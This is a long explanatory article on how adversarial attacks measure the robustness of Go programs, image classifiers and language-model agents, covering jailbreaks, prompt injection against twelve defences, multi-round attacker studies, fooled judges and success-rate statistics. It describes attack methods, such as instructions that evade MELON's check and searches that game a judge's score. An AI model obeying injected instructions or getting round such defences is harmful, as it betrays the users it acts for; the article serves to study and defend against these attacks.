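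The attacks also provide little evidence about how often KataGo would fail against ordinary opponents. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. If a dangerous ring appeared in one ordinary game in 100,000 and KataGo lost every such game, its win rate would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, only about 1,060 of the 106 million training games in KataGo's public run would include such a ring.

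But how often rings appear can change. Once players had read about the attack, they could make a ring on purpose, so a program's record against opponents who didn't know about the attack no longer predicted its results.

The implications for other AI systems are less clear. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings for achieving robustness, because the programs are extremely strong and the attacker has few legal moves. They expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks if defences fail even in Go. However, an attacker in Go can practise against a frozen copy of the program for as long as it likes and steer a game over hundreds of moves, while a program that reconstructs medical scans faces nothing comparable.

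Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They did not train a Go program another way, such as against varied opponents, to test this.

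## What do attacks measure in language models and the agents built on them?

Tests of language models lack two advantages of tests in Go, where an opponent can only make legal moves and the rules determine who has won. A language model's user can type anything, and somebody has to judge whether the answer counts as a failure.

Most of these tests use one of two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them when it reads the text on the user's behalf. Prompt injection is most dangerous in agents, which are language models that can also act, for instance by sending emails or deleting files.

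### Why the test for images no longer fits

Text has no equivalent of the small limit on pixel changes used in image attacks, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can leave it unchanged.

Limiting how much an attacker can change an input would not help with jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues point out that the model should never produce the harmful content, whatever the input, so researchers almost always allow any input. Some even let the attacker retrain the model. This makes it unclear which attacks are worth counting. For example, if a user types a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model may produce harmful text without revealing anything new about its weaknesses.

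The search is also harder, because the gradient is only a rough guide to which tokens to replace. There is no loss function for harm, so many attacks instead maximise the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known gradient method that makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely find better attacks by trial and error.

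Prompt injections are easier to score because a program can check, for example, whether the agent sent a forbidden email. But a realistic test needs a working environment with tools and accounts, and many researchers only simulate one. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so two teams may be testing different systems under the same name.

Rando and colleagues conclude that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, and that another decade of work may bring little real progress. They also discuss four opposing views.

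One objection is that the problems only look harder because researchers have stopped studying toy versions and now face real attackers. Another objection is that jailbreaks are simpler than attacks on images, because a language model only has to withhold certain content in every context, while a classifier has to recognise guacamole and also never apply that label to a cat. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is still difficult to define and check what the model must never do.

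Some researchers think that several layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users but warn that outsiders can't rigorously test a complicated, secret system. Another view is that newer models already resist attacks better than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful text under attack.

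They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrow, well-defined problems. By that standard, a prompt injection with a checkable goal is a better test than a jailbreak. The most informative measurements so far have come from prompt injection.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences with searches adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences.

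The defences work in four ways. Some add instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting marks part of the text so the model can distinguish the user's instructions from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group places a separate filter before or after the model. The remaining two use a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions for them must have come from the outside text.

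All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose some texts, score the results, keep the best and use them to propose new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of search:

- The gradient search chooses replacement tokens. They used it against only one defence.
- In the reinforcement-learning search, a language model writes an attack, sees the response and its score, and tries again, with five attempts per session. Training then makes the more successful kinds of attack more likely.
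- The evolutionary search is a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrites the promising attacks. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a plain record of success or failure would not show whether the search was getting closer.
- The human search was an online contest with more than 500 participants.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction, and in every case against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. Against MELON on one model, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. With a full description of MELON, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it found instructions that took effect only in the first of the two runs.

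The table gives results from AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings for a user. The static attack is one fixed template that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search, which uses up to 800 queries for each of about 80 test cases. MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to resist prompt injection.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | MetaSecAlign, static | MetaSecAlign, adaptive |
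|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 4% | 99% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 64% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 84% |

On MetaSecAlign, the static attack succeeded in 1% of cases against Spotlighting and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 99% of cases against either defense. Similarly, a defended version of the Go program KataGo beat the original opponent but lost to a retrained one.

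The row without a defence is the control condition, and it shows that the static attack reveals little about the defences. The attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not have shown whether any defence helped. On MetaSecAlign it worked only 5% of the time without a defence, so Spotlighting can account for at most four percentage points of the apparent safety.

The adaptive results are more mixed under the same control. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate only from 100% to 99% and raised the median number of queries in successful searches only from 13 to 14. On GPT-5 Mini, it lowered the success rate from 75% to 47%, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. This drop doesn't fit the claim by Nasr and colleagues that defences of this kind add no robustness to the undefended model. They expect that an attacker with a larger budget would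 succeed against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

PIGuard lowered the attack success rate on all three models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks enough legitimate text will also block some attacks, so the attack success rate is not very informative unless the tester also measures how useful the agent remains.

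Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original test, so the tasks differ, and they chose whichever search method seemed most likely to work. They also gave the attacker plenty of computation, to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A rate of 98% against one defence and 71% against another therefore doesn't show that the second is safer.

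When choosing the 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before they read any outside text. Hidden instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen test cases. These agents can do only a limited range of tasks, however, because many jobs require reading something before deciding what to do.

### What the human contest measured

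In the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, participants wrote text for an agent to read, watched what the agent did and tried again. Participants and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

As a group, people found more failures than the search, but the comparison favours them because up to several hundred worked on each combination and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations on their own. The best of them succeeded in 75%, which was more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

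The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. For four of the six models in the Spotlighting challenge, it was higher with the defence than without it, rising from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Spotlighting may have made the agent easier to fool, but a simpler explanation is that participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so someone who had found a successful attack had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it. The rate then depends on how participants tried to earn points as well as on how well the defence works.

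A very low attack success rate can be just as misleading. On some models, the rate with a defence rounds to 0.0%, yet Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge. A single successful attack can delete a user's files, however many earlier submissions failed.

### Attackers that learn over several rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures what an attacker gains by learning from its failures. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks and another defends. For example, the defender might assess a supplier while the attacker controls one answer in the supplier's questionnaire. A program then checks whether the defender gave the supplier an undeserved score.

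The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the replies and the program's feedback. The defender starts fresh each round, as a service would if an attacker kept opening new sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests.

Counting only the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds it reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and it was still rising when the contests ended. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has slightly different figures of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

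The gap is this large partly because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which favours low scores in the first round and higher ones later. A separate experiment gives better evidence that learning matters. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36. Both groups had 15 attempts, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference.

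The attacker's success also depends on the defender's memory. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. A test that starts a new session for every attempt may therefore overstate the danger in one long conversation, and a test within a single conversation may understate what an attacker can do with many sessions.

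The result also depends on which model attacks. Across all defenders, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have judged all three defenders much safer. Jain and colleagues note that a model may refuse to write some attacks, so a low success rate can reflect the attacker's safety training.

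Models can have opposite weaknesses that an average over the scenarios doesn't show. Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with 60 contests per defender. In one, the defender had to protect a previous user's password, and attacks succeeded 30 times against Opus, six times against GPT-5.4 and three times against Gemini. In the other, the attacker forged reviewers' scores to get a scientific paper accepted. That worked 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus.

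A defence can also reduce one weakness without reducing another. When Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text, successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in the forged-score scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The attacker wrote new attacks against the changed defender in every contest, which makes the result stronger evidence for the defence than a test with old attacks would have been.

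Jain and colleagues tested how well old attacks work by replaying 62 successful sequences three times each against every model. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model that had originally failed, so even a proven attack doesn't work reliably. They succeeded only 12% of the time against the other models. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only six of 114. A new model can therefore look safe on a static attack set mainly because the attacks were found on a different model.

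### Who decides whether an attack has worked?

Hundreds of thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so researchers often have another language model judge whether each answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe three ways such a judge distorts the score.

Many judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Suppose 100 attacks lead to 60 refusals, 30 vague but harmless answers and 10 harmful ones. The reported success rate is then 40%, when it should be 10%. People without expert knowledge don't always judge better, because they can't easily tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work.

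Attacks can also fool the judge. The risk is greatest when the search uses the judge's score as its goal, because anything that raises the score then counts as progress. Nasr and colleagues saw this when testing StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in outside text. The attacker was supposed to make the model output a certain phrase, and it learned to repeat that phrase many times in the attack text. This raised the score because language models tend to continue a repetition, but it was not meaningful evidence about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such tricks.

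The third distortion arises when a defence uses a filter similar to the judge. Suppose 20 attacks each draw a harmful answer from a model, and the judge recognises 15 of those answers as harmful. A filter that recognises the same 15 will block them. The measured success rate is then zero, although five harmful answers still get through.

A lenient judge makes an attack look stronger than it is, while a shared filter makes a defence look stronger than it is, so a tester can't correct for the judge by adding a safety margin to the result. Checking a random sample by hand, including answers the judge labelled harmless, would let the tester estimate both kinds of error.

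Fixed rules avoid some of these problems but create others. Jain and colleagues used programs to check the defender's output for particular words, numbers or decisions. Some programs ignored secrets in text that looked like a refusal, so they missed cases in which the defender quoted the secret while refusing a request. Another counted every approval of code that was originally faulty as a success for the attacker, even if the attacker had repaired the code first.

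When Jain and colleagues searched the defenders' entire output for protected information, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152 of the 945 contests. Opus had the fewest failures under the original rules, with 25 compared with 30 for GPT-5.4, but under the broader rules it had 48 and GPT-5.4 had 34. Neither gap is large enough to show which model is safer. The broader rules also have a drawback, because they count it as a failure when a defender merely repeats a secret the attacker already knew.

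Even checking whether an agent carried out a hidden instruction takes some human judgement. AgentDojo checks this automatically from the agent's actions, but Nasr and colleagues found cases in the contest where this check was wrong, and they had people review the submissions that participants appealed.

### What developers publish

Developers now report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker has, what it can learn from them and what kind of agent it attacks.

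VentureBeat reports the attack success rates that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding setting, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. A single figure for the model would not have shown how much the success rate depends on the number of attempts and the setting.

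Later models have much lower rates. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports figures from Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5. Adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If the 0.41% is a share of attempts, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed about 0.8 times per scenario on average. If it is a share of scenarios, attacks would succeed in only about one scenario in 244.

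Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 5 in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on its browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. The headline's suggestion that the problem may be solved rests on this result. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks still succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

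Results also depend on how the attacker adapts. Anthropic has tested its browser agents with an internal program that tries and combines many techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts per environment. Such an attacker is much stronger than a fixed template, but it could miss a weakness that none of the known techniques exploits. People might find that weakness, and Anthropic's June card includes tests by outside attackers and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults. The company has kept testing for prompt injection since then, including in its September card for Fable 5.1 and its November card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

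OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to carry out attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card in August. When GPT-Red posed as a user and tried to override higher-priority instructions, about 0.05% of its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attack instructions were in material that an agent read through a tool, average success rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6 were between 2.94% and 3.77%. An agent can therefore be much easier to mislead through a web page or a file than through a user's messages.

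These figures don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer, because OpenAI's rates are shares of attempts in its own test environments, while Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5 allows 15 attempts in a different set of tasks. Gray Swan's test is more useful for comparing models because the same outside firm tests all of them. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result on that test to date.

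The success rate of a developer's own attacker can also fall over time without any general gain in safety. If the developer trains each new model against that attacker, the decline partly reflects that specific training. Tests with newly trained attackers, or with people who have never worked with the developer's tools, could show how much of the improvement carries over to other attacks.

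## How can an attack-based test give the wrong answer?

An attack success rate can understate a system's fragility if the search for attacks was poor, or overstate it if the test counted the wrong things as failures. Earlier sections covered some of these errors, such as scoring one component instead of the whole car, leaving out the harmless patch in a robot test, and trusting an automated judge.

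A poor search can only make a system look too reliable, because it misses inputs that make the system fail. A system looks too fragile when the test counts inputs or failures that it should have excluded. Differences in the number of attempts can distort a comparison in either direction.

### Gradient masking

Some models make a gradient-based search fail even though bad inputs still exist, a property called gradient masking. The three-number classifier from the first section can show how this works. It gives the input (1, 1, −0.5) a score of 0.1 and answers "yes", and an attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers the score to −0.1. Suppose a developer adds a last step that turns every positive score into 1 and every other score into −1. The classifier still gives every input the same answer as before, so it is exactly as fragile. But its score is now flat except for a single jump, so the slope at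 the original input is zero. If projected gradient descent starts there, it has no direction to move in, and the attack fails.

Estimating the slope from the outputs fails too, because raising the first number by 0.01 leaves the score at 1. Random guessing does better, flipping the answer a quarter of the time, as it did on the original classifier. An attacker can also compute the attack on the original score, ignoring the last step, and use it on the stepped version, where it works every time.

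*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes gradient masking as disrupting an attack's search for inputs that fool the model without moving the boundaries between categories much. Some developers do this on purpose, for example by replacing smooth units in the network with hard thresholds. It can also happen by accident in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs.

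Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues had a remedy for each of its three forms:

- Some defences contained a step with no useful slope. The attackers used the slope of a similar smooth function instead, as Carlini and Wagner did for MP3 compression.
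- Some changed the input or the network at random, so a single gradient reflected only one random draw. The attackers averaged the gradient over many draws.
- Some passed the input through a long chain of repeated calculations. If each of 50 stages halves the slope, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵. When such a chain serves to make an input look more typical, the attacker can search directly among inputs that the chain leaves unchanged.

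Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues count as complete failure. The seventh kept 55%. The two defences without masking, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15%. We can't rank the defences by these figures, because the data and the attack budgets differed.

### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt enough

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences and brought the accuracy of each well below the published figure. Most were no more robust than a model without the defence.

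Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the time was weak. It does show that a paper's adaptive test could be a poor one. The new attacks used only well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

Another common mistake was using a loss function that can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and the attack maximises the sum of two scores, one for fooling each part. An input that scores 10 against the classifier and 0 against the detector totals 10, but the detector rejects it. An input that scores 3 against each totals only 6 but might get past both. Even a perfect search would pick the first input, so the attack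 would fail.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences they studied. Later experiments on language models suggest that this conclusion is too strong. An automated search usually beat the defence MELON without any information about it, and was more successful when given a description.

Researchers are still proposing defences and breaking them with new attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, but that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and doesn't protect against kinds of change that weren't used in training.

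### Unfinished searches and faulty code

An attack also has settings, such as the number and size of its steps. The defaults suit the models its designers tried it on, but may not suit a new defence. For small images or photographs with a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and in one case researchers found that even a white-box attack needed a million steps.

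Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, cite two defences whose developers had tested them with attacks of only seven and ten steps. They also found that four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) had a coding error in projected gradient descent, which returned the last input the search reached instead of the best one. If the search finds a failing input at step 40 and moves on to a harmless one at step 41, the program can report that the attack failed.

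A search can also get stuck where the loss is flat, even though a failing input exists elsewhere. More steps won't help, but a different loss function might. Pintor and colleagues wrote programs that detect this and five other kinds of failure, and used them on image classifiers, malware detectors and a program that recognises spoken keywords. One program calculates the loss at 100 points very close to the input. If the loss varies by 10% or more on average, the gradient there is probably too unstable to follow.

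Versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *AttackBench* (2024) compares 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings. For each image, the benchmark records the smallest perturbation with which each attack succeeds, and the smallest across all attacks becomes the standard. An attack that always matches the standard scores 100%.

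One test on small images allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network in total. The original version of APGD, an improved form of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. With a higher limit, the extra starts might have been an advantage.

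The original code can also be the weaker version. In a test on photographs, the original APGD scored 36.2%, while the version in another library scored 95.9%. The two used different loss functions, which probably explains most of the gap. A developer who picked the weaker version in either test would have concluded that the classifier was much more robust than it is.

### Combining attacks

Testers can guard against a weak attack by using several different ones and counting an input as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose attack A works on inputs 1 to 60 out of 100, and attack B works on inputs 41 to 100. Each has a success rate of 60%, but the system fails on all 100 inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend combining the results input by input before averaging. They add that the attacks must really differ, since similar ones tend to miss the same failures.

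The usual combination of attacks for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed series of four. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built combinations to fit the number of queries the tester chooses. Their method starts with no attacks. At each step it either adds an attack or runs one already chosen for longer, whichever brings the largest gain per query. They selected the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, using a score much like AttackBench's.

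With 12,000 queries per input, the new combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under a limit on the change to each pixel, on 12 under a limit on the perturbation's overall length, and on all 13 under a limit on the sum of the changes. Most of the differences were small. AutoAttack already scored more than 98% on every model under the per-pixel limit. The largest gain, on one model under the length limit, was from 93.7% to 98.4%.

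The comparison somewhat favours the new combinations. Scionis and colleagues computed the standard from the same pool of attacks that they used to build the combinations, and they estimated AutoAttack's results between ten tested budgets by drawing straight lines. They also point out that a score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better, so an attack outside the pool still might.

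The choice of a single budget can matter more than the choice between two good combinations. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, here a limit on the perturbation's overall length, 17 of 20 defences for small images moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

### Failures that should not count

A test makes a system look too fragile if it accepts invalid inputs, such as malware that no longer runs or, for language models, "harmful" requests that the developer's rules allow. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which breaks no reasonable reading of the developers' rules. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly broke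 OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Language models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, which seems to show poor safety, but some of those answers may have been to requests that the rules allow.

If the attack budget is very large, an attacked input may no longer have the same right answer. An attacker who may change every pixel by half of the brightness range can turn any image into the same plain grey square, and no classifier or person could do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues note that the budget at which images become unrecognisable depends on the images. People can often still read a handwritten digit after changes of 0.3 of the range, while changes of 0.2 make most small colour photographs unrecognisable. A tester can check whether a budget is too large by showing people a sample of the attacked inputs.

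The attack must also stay within the limits the developer stated. If a developer claims that a classifier resists perturbations up to a certain overall length, a longer perturbation that fools it doesn't disprove the claim. Carlini and colleagues still consider such a result useful, because it may show that the defence has little practical value.

Finally, some failures would have happened without the attack, as the robot tests showed. Some image studies attack only images that the classifier initially labels correctly, while others attack all of them. If a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 images and an attack makes it mislabel nine of the other 90, the first kind of study reports a success rate of 10%, and the second reports 19% because it includes the original errors.

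### Checks that expose a failed search

Some results are impossible if the search works well, whatever the system. The table lists checks for such results, most of them from Carlini and colleagues and from Athalye and colleagues.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Success never falls as the budget grows | A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows |
| Success rises with the number of steps, then levels off | A search that keeps its best result cannot get worse, and if doubling the steps still helps, the search was unfinished |
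| An unlimited budget always succeeds | The attacker can replace the input with one from another category |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | An attacker who knows the weights can ignore them and do whatever a black-box attacker does |
| Optimised changes beat random ones of the same size | The search could have chosen any of the random changes |
| The attack works on the same model without the defence | If it doesn't, its failure on the defended model shows nothing about the defence |

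The stepped classifier fails several of these checks. Random changes fool it while the gradient attack doesn't, and the gradient attack still fails with an unlimited budget because its search never moves. Average success rates can hide such a problem, so Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks input by input. If a black-box attack breaks some inputs that a white-box attack can't, the white-box attack needs improvement even if its overall success rate is higher. For the random check, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs.

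An attack can be too weak to test a defence properly even when the defence passes the checks for gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, an image classifier was 50.9% accurate without the noise and 60.6% accurate with it. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients at each step to cancel the noise, accuracy with the defence fell to 44.5%, more than six percentage points below the accuracy without the noise.

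AttackBench reports a similar case. The ART version of APGD that scored 26% still fooled the classifiers on 98.8% of images when perturbations of any size were allowed. It almost passed the unlimited-budget check, although it needed far larger perturbations than other attacks. That check detects a search that is completely stuck, but not one that is inefficient.

### Systems whose outputs are not labels

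Some of these checks need changes for systems that don't produce labels. The output of a program that reconstructs scans or forecasts the weather is judged by the size of its error, so the tester should check that the error grows with the budget and the number of steps. With an unlimited budget, the attacker could feed in another patient's measurements or another day's weather, so the search should find an error at least as large as that substitution causes. For speech, the original check still works, because an attacker with no limit on loudness can replace the recording with the chosen phrase.

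Testers can't validate an attack on a language model by checking that it succeeds when unlimited. An image classifier must give every label to some image, but a language model could refuse every request and so resist even an unlimited attack. Testers can instead run the attack on a model without safeguards, or on one known to be weak, and check that it succeeds there.

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is also less informative for text, where human attackers often beat a gradient search even on models that don't mask their gradients. Their success shows that the gradient search is too weak to test the model, but not why. Instead of making random changes of equal size, the tester can resend the original request once for each attempt the attack makes.

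For cars, robots and game players, chance can change the result of a run, so the checks apply to averages over many runs. In a single run, a stronger attack may do less harm by luck, which may explain some of the driving model Transfuser's scores.

### One attempt or a hundred

If an attack has a probability *p* of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

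$$P=1-(1-p)^K$$

Attack success rates can't be compared directly when they are based on different numbers of attempts. An attack that works on 2% of attempts succeeds in 18% of cases within 10 attempts, 64% within 50 and 87% within 100. A second attack that works on 10% of attempts but gets only five succeeds in 41% of cases. It appears less than half as strong as the first attack does with 100 attempts, although each of its attempts is five times as likely to work.

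Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of attacks on Llama 2, an open language model, that reported a success rate of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for a gradient attack. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request across 49 settings and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the gradient attack drew only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance that at least one succeeds.

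Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers per request under each setting to test whether the settings mattered. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, but the best of 49 answers succeeded more often as they raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random.

Two settings can have the same average success rate for one attempt but very different rates after many. Suppose that in one setting, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the others never do. The success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. In another setting, every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so practically all of them succeed within 49 attempts. The formula for repeated attempts therefore applies to each request separately, and a tester who knows only the average over requests can't use it to predict the result of more attempts. It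 also doesn't apply when the attacker learns from its failures.

A fair test of a jailbreak compares it with the unchanged request, sent the same number of times. For the 160 requests mentioned above, the original study reported that its best jailbreak succeeded in 88% of cases on Llama 2, using about 50 attempts, while the unchanged requests succeeded in 31% with one attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unchanged requests 50 times each, at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded. They used a different judge, so the remaining five-point difference is weak evidence that the jailbreak helped.

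High temperatures also produce nonsense, which a judge may mistake for a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated 50 harmful requests at an ordinary temperature. A small version of Llama 2 complied with none on the first attempt. Within 100 attempts, it had given at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests according to a language-model judge, and to about 42% according to an informal check by hand. A simple search for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent answers as harmful. Even the lowest figure shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

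The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on another small model, Vicuna. One places the request in a science-fiction story, and the other rewords it repeatedly. At first, the story got one attempt and succeeded for 32% of requests, while the rewording ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded for 64%. When each could produce at most five answers, the story succeeded for 66% and the rewording for 16%. This limit also left the rewording with a single starting point, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts would let readers compare the two attacks at any number they choose.

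### How precise is an attack success rate?

A test on a sample of inputs gives only an estimate of the rate for all inputs. If a share *r* of *n* independent test cases fails, a common approximation to the 95% confidence interval is

$$r\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

The interval for the rewording jailbreak's original 64% on 50 requests runs from about 51% to 77%, and the interval for the story's 32% runs from 19% to 45%. The choice of requests is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though with so few requests it could easily explain a gap of five points. The approximation gives intervals that are too narrow near 0% and 100%, so testers should use other methods there, such as the Wilson interval.

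The number *n* must count independent cases. Suppose a tester sends each of 50 requests 100 times, and 10% of the 5,000 answers are harmful. With *n* = 5,000, the interval is 10% plus or minus 0.8 points. But if all the harmful answers came from five requests that succeed every time, the test has measured only 50 independent cases, and the margin is about 8 points. The search also adds random variation, which a tester can measure by running the whole attack several times. Nguyen and colleagues did not do this, so they do not claim that their differences are statistically significant.

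An attack success rate can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong, for example when a faulty attack is tested on a million inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. First, they must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. It would not make sense, for instance, to compare the share of patients who survive two years under one treatment with the share who survive three years under another. Second, each test must measure its quantity accurately.

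Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee the second condition. If an attack truly succeeds in a share *a* of cases, and the judge flags a share *t* of the real successes and a share *f* of the harmless answers, the expected rate for one attempt per request is

$$r=ta+f(1-a)$$

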